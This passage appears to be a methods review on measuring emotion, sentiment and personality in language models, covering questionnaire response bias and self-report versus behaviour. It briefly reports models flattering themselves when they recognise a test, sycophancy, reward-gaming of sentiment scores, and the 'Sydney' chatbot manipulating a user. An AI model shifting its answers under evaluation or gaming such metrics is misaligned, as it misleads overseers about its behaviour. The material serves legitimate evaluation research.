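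An emotion label on a reply can refer to the topic, the user, a character in a story or the assistant's own voice. Labels on requests are ambiguous in the same way. Klinger's classifier, applied to what people type to chatbots, labelled 9% of creative-writing requests as fearful and 18% as joyful, because the requests carried the emotions of the stories people wanted.

Emotion researchers distinguish the person who feels an emotion (the experiencer) from what caused it (the stimulus) and whom it is directed at (the target). They also separate the emotions of the writer, of people in the text and of the reader. Readers' emotions are the hardest to predict. Klinger's classifiers averaged 0.29 on them and about 0.55 on writers' emotions, so a measure of the emotion a reply expresses is a poor guide to whether it comforts the reader.

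A codebook can keep these apart with four rules:

1. Label the user's message separately, without looking at the reply.
2. Mark each passage of the reply as the assistant's own voice, a character's, a quotation, or a draft for the user to send.
3. For each emotion, record who has it and what it is directed at.
4. Don't label an emotion only because the text mentions it. "Anxiety can cause chest pain" expresses no fear.

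| Passage | Whose emotion | Emotion | Directed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry" | The assistant's voice | Sympathy | The user |
| "outrageous" | The assistant's voice | Anger | The landlord's behaviour |
| "you can win this" | The assistant's voice | Optimism | The user's case |

If the reply had been "You must be furious", the coder would attribute the anger to the user. "The assistant's voice" refers to how the text presents its speaker, and leaves open whether anything inside the model corresponds to the emotion.

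Mirroring doesn't appear in the table because a coder can't see it in a single reply. The anger in "outrageous" might echo the tenant's, or the model might have used the word in reply to a calm tenant. To find out, researchers have to send the same request in different moods and compare the replies. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) reports that GPT-4 usually answered negative prompts in a neutral or positive tone and almost never answered neutral or positive prompts negatively.

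Zhang and Yu asked Jev, a system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, whether a text contained signs of an emotion and, if so, whether the emotion was the speaker's own. They then multiplied the two probabilities to get a score. A frightening story might get 0.9 for signs of fear but 0.1 for the speaker's own fear, giving a score of 0.09. On the eleven-emotion tweets, this rule alone scored slightly lower than asking directly (50.5% against 52.5%). That isn't strong evidence against separating the questions, since most tweets are in the writer's own voice and telling the voices apart adds little to the benchmark score.

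### Comparing models, languages and users

Varastehnezhad and colleagues also found differences between the eight systems. Average optimism ranged from 0.59 for Copilot to 0.72 for Llama, while the kind of user made little difference (average fear stayed between 0.61 and 0.63). The systems all answered the same questions, so topic alone can't explain the gaps, although some systems may name the condition more often. The published averages for gratitude match those for disapproval across all eight systems, six kinds of user and three conditions, which suggests that one set of numbers was mistakenly copied over the other. The paper's warning that Mixtral sounds disapproving is partly based on those numbers.

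*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compares two ways of getting a model to give advice in the style of another language. Won and Hu put 600 questions about personal relationships to eight models. In the first method, the model answered in one of 12 languages and software translated the answer into English. In the second, the model answered in English after being told to reply as a native speaker of that language. They scored the answers with LIWC and with GPT-4o as a judge.

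The native-speaker instruction raised LIWC's positive-tone score by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the translated answers, but lowered the judge's rating of social attunement (attention to people's feelings and relationships) by 0.20. In one example, a user complained that his wife kept changing their plans. The translated German answer called this "emotionally very taxing" and said his frustration was normal. It scored 35 for tone and 5 out of 5 for attunement. The native-speaker answer began with a rule for confirming plans, and scored 82 for tone and 4 for attunement. As in the landlord reply, acknowledging a bad situation lowered the word-list score. The judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the eight models rated, so self-preference may have affected some ratings.

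The language of a prompt can also change how a model uses a rating scale. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) predicted that models would rate calm, pleasant states as more desirable when prompted in Chinese than in English. The ratings were instead higher in English (4.93 against 4.72), and English prompts often raised ratings of excited states too. This looks more like a general tendency to give higher ratings in English than a cultural preference for one kind of emotion.

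*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how a model describes a group from how it treats a user who belongs to it. To compare treatment between users, it recommends keeping the request identical and changing only the cue to the user's identity. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 requests for career advice and eight descriptions of the user, such as "a younger male immigrant professional". VADER sentiment scores varied more between groups for Llama 3.1 than for GPT-4, which instead hedged more when it advised younger men. The study collected only one answer per combination, so for any single request it can't separate differences between users from random variation.

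In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four models to play characters of different races, genders and ages, showed them 600 news headlines, and asked for ratings such as "happy", "neutral" or "unhappy". The ratings were more negative for Black than for White characters in 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons. This is good evidence that the models associate race with negative emotion, but it doesn't show that they would write more negatively to Black users.

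Racial stereotypes can affect how LLM judges label emotion. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated text as angrier when its dialect was associated with a racial minority. If a chatbot adopts its users' dialects, such a judge could rate its replies to some users as angrier when only the dialect differs.

### Sentiment as a stand-in for bias

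*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023) reviewed bias tests, 26% of which looked for lower sentiment in text about marginalised groups. Sheng and colleagues had already shown how this can mislead. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete phrases such as "The woman worked as", replaced the mention of the group with "XYZ", and asked three people to label each sentence for both sentiment and regard. They kept 302 sentences.

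| Correlation with people's regard labels | Sentences about respect | Sentences about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| People's sentiment labels | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER scores | 0.69 | 0.54 |

A more accurate sentiment tool would only partly solve the problem, because even human sentiment labels fell well short of matching regard labels in sentences about jobs. Those sentences tend to use neutral words for occupations society looks down on. For example, VADER rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. Sheng and colleagues scored 500 completions for each group and type of phrase, and the gaps in negative scores between groups were generally larger for regard than for sentiment. Using VADER alone would therefore have underestimated the bias. The researchers trained their regard classifier on only 212 sentences, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

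*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found few notable differences in sentiment polarity between groups. For instance, GPT-4o mini's texts about women scored 0.14 and its texts about men scored 0.11. Texts with such similar scores can still describe women and men in very different jobs or roles.

Equal scores across groups aren't always the right goal, because an accurate account of a group's persecution will be negative. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adjusts for this by subtracting the negative-regard score of a matching Wikipedia passage from that of the model's text. Any bias in the Wikipedia passage therefore affects the corrected score.

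### When polarity is enough

Polarity works best when a text has one speaker, one target and a fixed topic, as most product reviews do. Developers can use it, like other crude counts, to detect that something has changed between two versions of a model, and people can then read the replies whose scores fell most. Sarcasm weakens even these uses, because it reverses the meaning of positive words. On one of Zhang and Yu's two sarcasm datasets, the five models scored only 0.60 to 0.77.

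Polarity is a poor measure of warmth or support, especially when users share bad news, and it would be an even worse training target. A model rewarded for higher word-list scores could raise the landlord reply's score from −0.33 to 1 by cutting "I'm so sorry" and "outrageous" and keeping only "you can win this".

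## Personality questionnaires answered by models

Sentiment labels describe individual texts. To learn about a model's general tendencies, many researchers ask it about itself, using questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The most popular ones cover the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The answers are self-reports, and they are only useful if they predict what the model does when it isn't being asked about itself.

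### How a model takes a questionnaire

The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, and the longer IPIP-NEO has 300. Each item is a short statement, such as "I am the life of the party", which the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some items are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with them lowers the score. For example, "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism and "I keep my cool" counts against it. A typical procedure has four steps:

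1. Start a new conversation that contains one item, the rating scale and an instruction to reply with a number.
2. Repeat this many times and average the answers, or read the probability of each permitted answer if the provider reveals it.
3. Subtract the averages for reverse-keyed items from 6.
4. Average all the items for each trait.

If a model's average answers on a five-point scale are 4 for "I worry about things" and 2 for "I keep my cool", reverse-scoring the second item changes its 2 to a 4, so the neuroticism score, which is the mean of the two items, is also 4.

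Asking each question in a new conversation prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead gave a random answer to the first question of a survey about Amazon's product recommendations, then showed the model all the previous answers each time it chose the next one. They report that four older models generally met their criteria for validity. But a model shown a 6 out of 7 on one question about usefulness will probably choose a similar score on the next, so part of the consistency between answers may come from the transcript.

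### The case for the scores

The most thorough study is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025). They tested 18 models. Calculating reliability statistics requires many profiles, but a model with a fixed prompt has only one, so they combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of listing the answers to create 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The biographies contained details such as a favourite holiday or hobby. Each respondent took both Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related constructs, including aggression and creativity.

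Base models, which have only learned to continue text, did badly. Cronbach's alpha for the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, while reliability for a version trained to follow instructions was mostly in the mid to high 0.90s. The larger tuned models also gave similar scores on the two questionnaires:

| Model | Average correlation for the same trait | Average correlation between different traits (ignoring sign) |
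|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |

The last column follows from the published gap between the two kinds of correlation. Its high values suggest that something besides the five traits made many scores rise and fall together, such as how favourably each simulated respondent described itself.

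Serapio-García and colleagues also changed the scores on purpose. They described a character with trait adjectives at nine levels, for example from "extremely silent" to "extremely talkative". In 11 of 12 models, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80. Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *MindShift* with the MMPI, a clinical inventory of 567 true-or-false statements. When they added a strong description of a psychological problem to a persona, the matching score moved in the right direction 98% to 100% of the time in large tuned models.

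These results show that a tuned model can answer hundreds of separate questions consistently, as a described character would, which is useful for simulating characters. They are much weaker evidence that the model has a stable profile of its own, because the differences between respondents came from the biographies in the prompts. Different biographies might have produced different statistics.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

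Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, removed the personas. They gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 tuned models, counted each model as one respondent, and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

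Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, and $k_j$ is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. $b_i$ is the respondent's tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the item's content, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise.

Suppose a model answers 4 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" on an agreement scale with a midpoint of 3. A trait would shift the two answers in opposite directions, and a response bias would shift them in the same direction. Half the difference between the answers estimates how far the trait is from the midpoint, and their average minus 3 estimates the bias. Here the trait estimate is 0 and the bias estimate is 1, so the answers suggest that the model tends to agree but give no sign that it is anxious or calm.

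People who gave higher ratings to ordinary items tended to give lower ratings to reverse-keyed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. If $r$ is this correlation, bias accounts for a share $(1 + r)/2$ of the differences between respondents. For neuroticism, $r$ was 0.68 for models and −0.82 for people, so the shares are 84% and 9%. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item.

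The same equation shows how a scale can have an excellent alpha without measuring a trait. After scoring, the covariance between items $j$ and $l$ is $\sigma_\theta^2 + k_jk_l\sigma_b^2$, where $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of trait and bias across respondents. If no items are reverse-keyed, $k_jk_l$ is always 1, and the bias raises every covariance just as a trait would. If half of the $n$ items are reverse-keyed, the average covariance is $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2/(n-1)$, so the bias lowers alpha and can even make it negative.

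Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments, including questionnaires about risk-taking and gambling tasks. The models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 when few or no items were reversed, but fell to around zero or below when about half were. Reversed items often contain "not", which models can misread, but the personality results barely changed when the researchers used only reversed items without negation.

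The 81% to 90% figure describes differences *between* models. If developers train their models towards much the same character, the trait differences will be small, and even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining variation. The figure also comes mainly from open models, which made up 46 of the 56 and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half as much bias on average (0.23 against 0.48), though still more than the average human profile (0.09).

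The MMPI has built-in scales that detect careless or indiscriminate answers. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded Falcon-7B Instruct because it answered "true" to 96% of the statements. The Big Five questionnaires have no such scales, so researchers have to compare ordinary and reversed items themselves.

### Flattering answers

Reverse-keyed items don't remove social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A respondent who wants to look calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", exactly as a calm respondent would.

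Models' average profiles look flattering. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives GPT-5 a conscientiousness score of 4.69 against a human average of 3.55, a gap of about 1.6 human standard deviations. Its neuroticism score was 2.11 against 3.04, and its extraversion was close to the human average. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) reports that in a German-language comparison, seven models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. The models' answers were fairly stable over ten repetitions.

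A flattering profile could still be accurate, since a chatbot may well be more patient than most people. Better evidence of bias comes from changing the test while keeping the model the same, as Salecha and colleagues did in 2024. According to Contreras, they found that models' scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models answered more items in one conversation. The shift was larger in more capable models. Salecha and colleagues' explanation is that more items make it easier for a model to detect that it is taking a personality test. Presenting one item per conversation should reduce this effect, but a single item with a five-point scale may still be easy to recognise as part of a test.

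### Order, wording and language

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of the answer options on tests of sexism, racism and morality, which should make no difference to the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, about what random choices among the test's six options would give. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test. Small changes of wording affected the 17 models' answers much less. Most models kept at least 75% of their answers when a question mark replaced a colon at the end of the prompt, and most were about as consistent as people when researchers rephrased the items.

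The language of a questionnaire also affects models' scores. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, found that translating items changed scores by 5% to 20%. In a *Royal Society Open Science* study, described in PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026), five chatbots answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire in English and Chinese, and one of them also answered it in French. Each chatbot completed each of its versions 30 times, and the language measurably changed the profiles. *AIPsychoBench* also reported that models refused nearly 30% of standard items, whereas Contreras had a refusal rate below 0.1% for every model tested in 2026, so refusals depend on the items and the models.

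That questionnaire has equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, so a constant tendency to agree should cancel out of the scores. The differences between the two languages could still come from translation, different ideas of what makes a good answer, or a real difference in the chatbots' behaviour. The scores would be informative about behaviour only in the last case, and testing for it would require samples of ordinary replies in both languages.

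### Whether the items group as they do in people

The Big Five came from a statistical pattern. People who agree that they are talkative also tend to agree that they are outgoing, and factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables that could explain such correlations. In its simplest form, the answer to item $j$ is

$$X_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j\xi + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\xi$ is the hidden trait, $\tau_j$ is the average answer when the trait is zero, and the loading $\lambda_j$ shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Measurement invariance requires these numbers to match between groups. A weaker version requires only equal loadings.

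Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested whether models' answers have the same structure as people's. Jung and colleagues describe the resulting factors as arbitrary and say they did not match the human ones. Contreras summarises an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, which gave a Big Five questionnaire to three models. The items did not cluster into five groups, the five-factor model fitted poorly even when alpha seemed acceptable, and the models' tendency to agree with opposite items amounted to as much as 1.5 points on the scale.

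*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have one at all. In both cases, a model's agreeableness score of 4.2 can't be compared with the same score from a person. Applying factor analysis to models is itself a problem, though, because it needs a sample of respondents, and researchers disagree about whether a model is one respondent or a population of possible characters. Jung and colleagues left out both factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha for this reason.

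### A questionnaire written for models

The problem may be that human questionnaires cover activities such as going to parties, which models don't do, rather than things they do, such as refusing requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users. Contreras wrote the questionnaire with the guardedness and verbosity scales to test this idea. Its 300 items about model behaviour consisted of 240 statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 scenarios with four possible responses each. One statement was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The items avoided words such as "feel" and "enjoy", which imply an inner life.

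Contreras ran a factor analysis on the first 15 of each model's 30 runs, kept five factors and 100 of the statements, and found nearly the same factors in the other 15 runs. The factors also reappeared when Contreras averaged each model's answers to each statement. None of the five correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after correction for multiple comparisons.

The 151 human raters scored 300 of the models' 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each scored all the replies except those from their own developer's models. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

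| Scale | What a high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts, structures answers, engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
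| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, so the questionnaire could have predicted their ratings, but it mostly did not. The 95% interval for the average correlation between questionnaire scores and human ratings ran from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate link on average, though the interval for each separate scale is wide. On guardedness, Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it two standard deviations below the average model, but people rated its replies slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it a little below average, but people rated its replies almost two standard deviations above.

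Verbosity is a partial exception. Self-reported verbosity correlated with human ratings at 0.40, and it also had a small positive link with them within individual prompts, in 13 of the 20. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reports of verbosity may match human ratings better because padding is easy to see, although people rated guardedness even more consistently and self-reports of it did not match their ratings at all.

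Replacing the human vocabulary didn't close the gap, which is good evidence that the vocabulary was not the main obstacle. It is less clear that the gap lies between self-description and behaviour. The statements and scenarios about the same tendencies were both self-reports, yet they ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Part of the gap may therefore lie between multiple-choice answers and ordinary conversation. Each scale also had only four prompts, so some tendencies may have had little chance to appear in the replies.

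### Why judges are a poor check on self-reports

The responsiveness scale correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. If a researcher had tested it against the LLM judges alone, it would have looked well supported. Agreement among the judges would not have exposed the problem, because they could all share the same error.

Suppose that the self-reports, human ratings and judge ratings all measure a single construct with different amounts of noise, and that their correlations with it are $a$, $h$ and $j$, all positive. The self-reports and human ratings would then correlate at $ah$. The judge ratings would correlate with them at $aj$ and $hj$, and the product of those two correlations, $ahj^2$, cannot be larger than $ah$. So the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. It was 0.18, which suggests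 that the self-reports and judge ratings share something that the human ratings lack.

With only 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance. Comparing 0.53 with 0.18 directly gave a p-value of 0.042, without correction for testing several scales. The link between self-reports and judges' ratings remained after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so a preference among judges for long, heavily formatted answers does not seem to explain it. Judges did rely heavily on length when rating verbosity, where their ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

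### Questions about a specific act

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that models' coherent Big Five profiles did not predict their choices in behavioural tasks. Broad traits also predict particular acts poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, which complicates this finding. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers replaced the broad traits with measures from the theory of planned behaviour, which cover attitudes and intentions towards one act in one setting. They might ask a model, for example, whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

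Eleven models each did four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of giving in to social pressure (sycophancy), a test of whether stated confidence is reliable (honesty), and a word-sorting test of implicit bias. They did each task under 54 conditions, which differed in temperature, random seed, system prompt and the policy that the questions described. The correlations below show whether a model's answers and behaviour varied together across those conditions. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour under a given condition matched between the two setups.

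| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, answers to specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on the first three tasks, similar to what studies of people find for intentions. The best Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. Part of this difference came from priming. When a question describes a cautious policy, the model may endorse it and then act on it because the text is still in its context.

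Separate conversations remove that influence. The link between self-reports and behaviour then disappeared for sycophancy. The models still gave fairly similar self-reports (a correlation of 0.59 between setups), but their behaviour changed completely, so the questions had been acting as a prompt. The link for implicit bias remained, but it was inverse. Models sorted words in a *more* stereotyped way when they reported stronger intentions to be unbiased. Kocielnik and colleagues expected a mismatch because people's explicit and implicit attitudes often diverge. Researchers can still use a stable inverse relation for prediction, but only if they have already measured the behaviour and know to reverse the sign.

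The link between self-reports and behaviour also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the two were measured in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across all the measures combined. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's link was negative (−0.53) even within one conversation. Assigning personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the link for any model that had lost it.

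This study tests whether one model's answers follow changes in its behaviour, while Contreras tests whether answers can rank different models. A scale could track changes within one model but fail to rank different models, so the two sets of results are compatible. The separate-conversation figures are the relevant ones for predicting how a deployed model will act, because users don't normally begin by having the model fill in a questionnaire about the task.

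### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues paired each of their three tests with a task that resembles ordinary use. They compared sexism scores with the gendered words in reference letters for men and women, and racism scores with whether a model recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. For morality, they asked models for advice on dilemmas and checked which values the advice supported.

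Scores on the different tests correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. For example, the correlation between sexism and racism scores was 0.47 across the 17 models, though with so few models, even a correlation this large just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of the tests predicted the models' behaviour well. Models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low for sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

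One plausible reason is that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a trained refusal to endorse prejudice, while a request for a reference letter does not. Strengthening this training would then improve a model's test score without making its letters fairer. The study used only one task per construct, and counting gendered words in letters is a narrow measure of sexism. The results show that a low questionnaire score does not prove a model is safe to use, but they are too limited to show that questionnaire scores and behavior on tasks are generally opposed.

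### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients for up to four weeks. They first asked the models open questions about their early history, relationships and fears, then gave them standard questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms and personality.

By the cut-offs used for people, the answers from ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all reached the threshold for several conditions, and Gemini's scores were the most severe. Grok and especially Gemini produced text that described their training as a chaotic childhood with strict parents, and safety testing as abuse. The scores depended heavily on the format of the questions. When ChatGPT and Grok were given a whole questionnaire at once, they often identified it and gave answers that showed few symptoms, but item-by-item questions in the style of therapy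 could produce high scores.

Khadangi and colleagues claim that these answers go beyond role-play and reflect internalised "self-models of distress", though they make no claim about subjective experience. But a model could give the same answers without any lasting representation of distress. The prompts cast it as a therapy client and asked about a painful past, and its training data contains many accounts of therapy and of how companies train chatbots, which it could combine into a consistent story. The clinical cut-offs add little support for the claim, because nobody has shown that a score means the same in a model as in a patient.

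Researchers could run a stronger test by giving the models an equally detailed but cheerful history and checking whether the distress persists. They could also check whether the scores predict a model's behavior in unrelated conversations, such as how it responds to criticism of its work.

### New tests or adapted ones

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* argues for tests designed for AI from the start. Meyer and colleagues also want dedicated tests, partly because many items in human tests assume the respondent has a body or a will. Jung and colleagues would instead adapt human tests, keeping the psychological theory but replacing statements about oneself with tasks that resemble real use. Their approach builds on decades of work on what sexism or morality includes, which developers of a new test would have to redo.

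The evidence doesn't clearly favour either questionnaires written for models or those adapted from human psychology. The items Contreras wrote specifically for models predicted behaviour little better than human questionnaires had. Kocielnik and colleagues used questions based on a human theory, and these worked much better than Big Five questions, probably because they named a specific act. How closely the questions match the behaviour seems to matter more than whether the test was meant for people. New items do have an advantage in content, because they can cover behaviour that researchers can check in a model's replies, such as adding unrequested context, instead of traits they can't check there, such as liking parties.

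Any questionnaire also needs a way to separate traits from response bias. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the rating scale for half of the items, so that a preference for high numbers no longer produces a high score. This is easy to do, but nobody has tested it yet, and it would not correct for social desirability bias.

Questionnaires are attractive mainly because they take little work, but validating them removes much of that advantage. To find out whether a scale works, researchers have to collect ordinary replies from models and have people rate them. Those ratings already describe the models in the study, so the questionnaire saves work only if the link between its scores and behaviour also holds for new models.

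## Persona and manner rated from what models write

Researchers can rate a model's ordinary replies instead of giving it a questionnaire. They have to decide whether they are rating the model's own manner or that of a persona it has adopted, because the same model can write as a patient tutor in one conversation and a sarcastic pirate in the next.

### Three meanings of "persona"

A persona is the character a model presents in its text. Researchers use the word for an assigned role, a default character, and a character that emerges in conversation, and each needs different evidence.

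A prompt can assign a model a role, such as "You are a shy librarian". To test whether the role had an effect, researchers send the same requests with and without it and check whether the replies' ratings move towards the description. One shy-sounding reply is weak evidence, since the model might have written it without the role.

An assistant's default character is how it writes when nobody gives it a role. Evidence for it would be a manner that persists across many unrelated requests and differs from other models' manner. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for measuring such traits, mentions concerns about an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. That version's answers on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, were wordy and full of emoji. As with LLM judges, researchers need to record a model's exact version and any hidden instructions.

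An emergent character develops during a conversation. St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes journalists' 2023 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot "Sydney", which claimed to have spied on, fallen in love with, or murdered its developers, and encouraged a journalist to leave his wife. GPT-4 powered both Sydney and its successor, Copilot, so the name of the underlying model is not enough to predict the character.

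Transcripts like these show that a strange character can appear, but they don't show how often, because journalists publish the striking ones. Researchers could test whether the conversation produced the character by copying the conversation at several points and adding the same unrelated request to each copy. If the odd manner appears in the later copies but not in the earlier ones or in a fresh conversation, the preceding messages probably caused it.

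### Four ways to score manner

*Reader ratings.* Readers score each reply on a scale, for example from 1 (cold) to 5 (warm), and researchers average the scores. If one reader's ratings have a reliability of $r_1$, the average of $k$ readers has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}.$$

With an $r_1$ of 0.25, four readers reach 0.57 and twelve reach 0.80. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the readers share.

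*LLM judges with a rubric.* *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, turned concepts such as emotional support into 809 yes-or-no behaviours, each marked as good or bad for the user. The team simulated 48,540 conversations with ten models, an average of six per behaviour and model, and had an LLM judge score them. The judge matched the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed, with a kappa of 0.67. Six conversations are too few to judge one model on one behaviour reliably, so averages over many behaviours are more trustworthy.

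*Pairwise comparison.* A person or judge sees two replies to the same request and picks, say, the warmer one. Software then gives each model a rating that best explains the choices. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, the chance that model A wins against model B is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings are relative. If every model became equally more flattering, their Elo scores for flattery would stay the same.

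Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes this method for tests of office work. One of three judges from different developers decides each comparison, which limits self-preference. The company's evaluation tables don't include AA-PersonalityBench, its October 2026 personality benchmark, so these details may not apply to that test.

Software can count the words, emoji or apologies in each reply. These counts are as crude as counts of refusal phrases, but they can show that a judge's ratings of "warmth" mostly follow reply length.

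### Self-reports and decisions

A model's tone may also be a poor guide to its choices. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a Big Five questionnaire and 11 short scenarios, each designed to test one narrow part of a trait, such as sociability or anxiety. In each scenario, the model chose a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explained the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scored the number and explanation together from 1 to 5.

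Yang and colleagues first tested each scenario on 47 or 94 people. Over three rounds, they revised scenarios that failed and kept only those where people's scores correlated significantly with their questionnaire answers. The final correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. They acknowledge that this selection may have inflated the correlations, and they haven't yet tested the final set on new people. They also had four people rate 200 of the responses. The judge's score matched their median rating 64% of the time and was within one point of it 98.5% of the time.

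They measure the difference between self-report and behaviour with a "knowledge–decision gap":

$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(K_i^{(m)} - D_i^{(m)}\right)^2.$$

$K_i$ is the questionnaire score for trait $i$, $D_i$ is the score from the decisions, and $M$ is the number of runs, here three.

| Respondent | Gap |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 |
| People | 0.45 |
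| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.83 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.17 |

Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap than people, but the comparison is less informative than it looks. People's average questionnaire and decision scores differed by at most 0.18 points on any trait, which would produce a gap of only about 0.01. Nearly all of the human gap must therefore come from individual differences that cancel out in the averages. GPT-4o's average scores account for 0.27 of its 0.28 gap. Yang and colleagues had also rescaled the decision scores to match the spread of people's questionnaire scores, which pulls the human averages together.

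A small gap doesn't necessarily mean consistency either, because a model that scored 3 on everything would have a gap of zero. Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest gap, but Yang and colleagues point out that its scores clustered around the midpoint of the scale.

A more useful question is whether models that report more of a trait also show more of it in their decisions. Across the 14 models, correlations calculated from the published averages range from −0.42 for neuroticism to 0.45 for conscientiousness, with a mean of −0.03. With so few models, none of the five correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero, but their mean is close to the 0.09 that Contreras found with ordinary replies and human raters.

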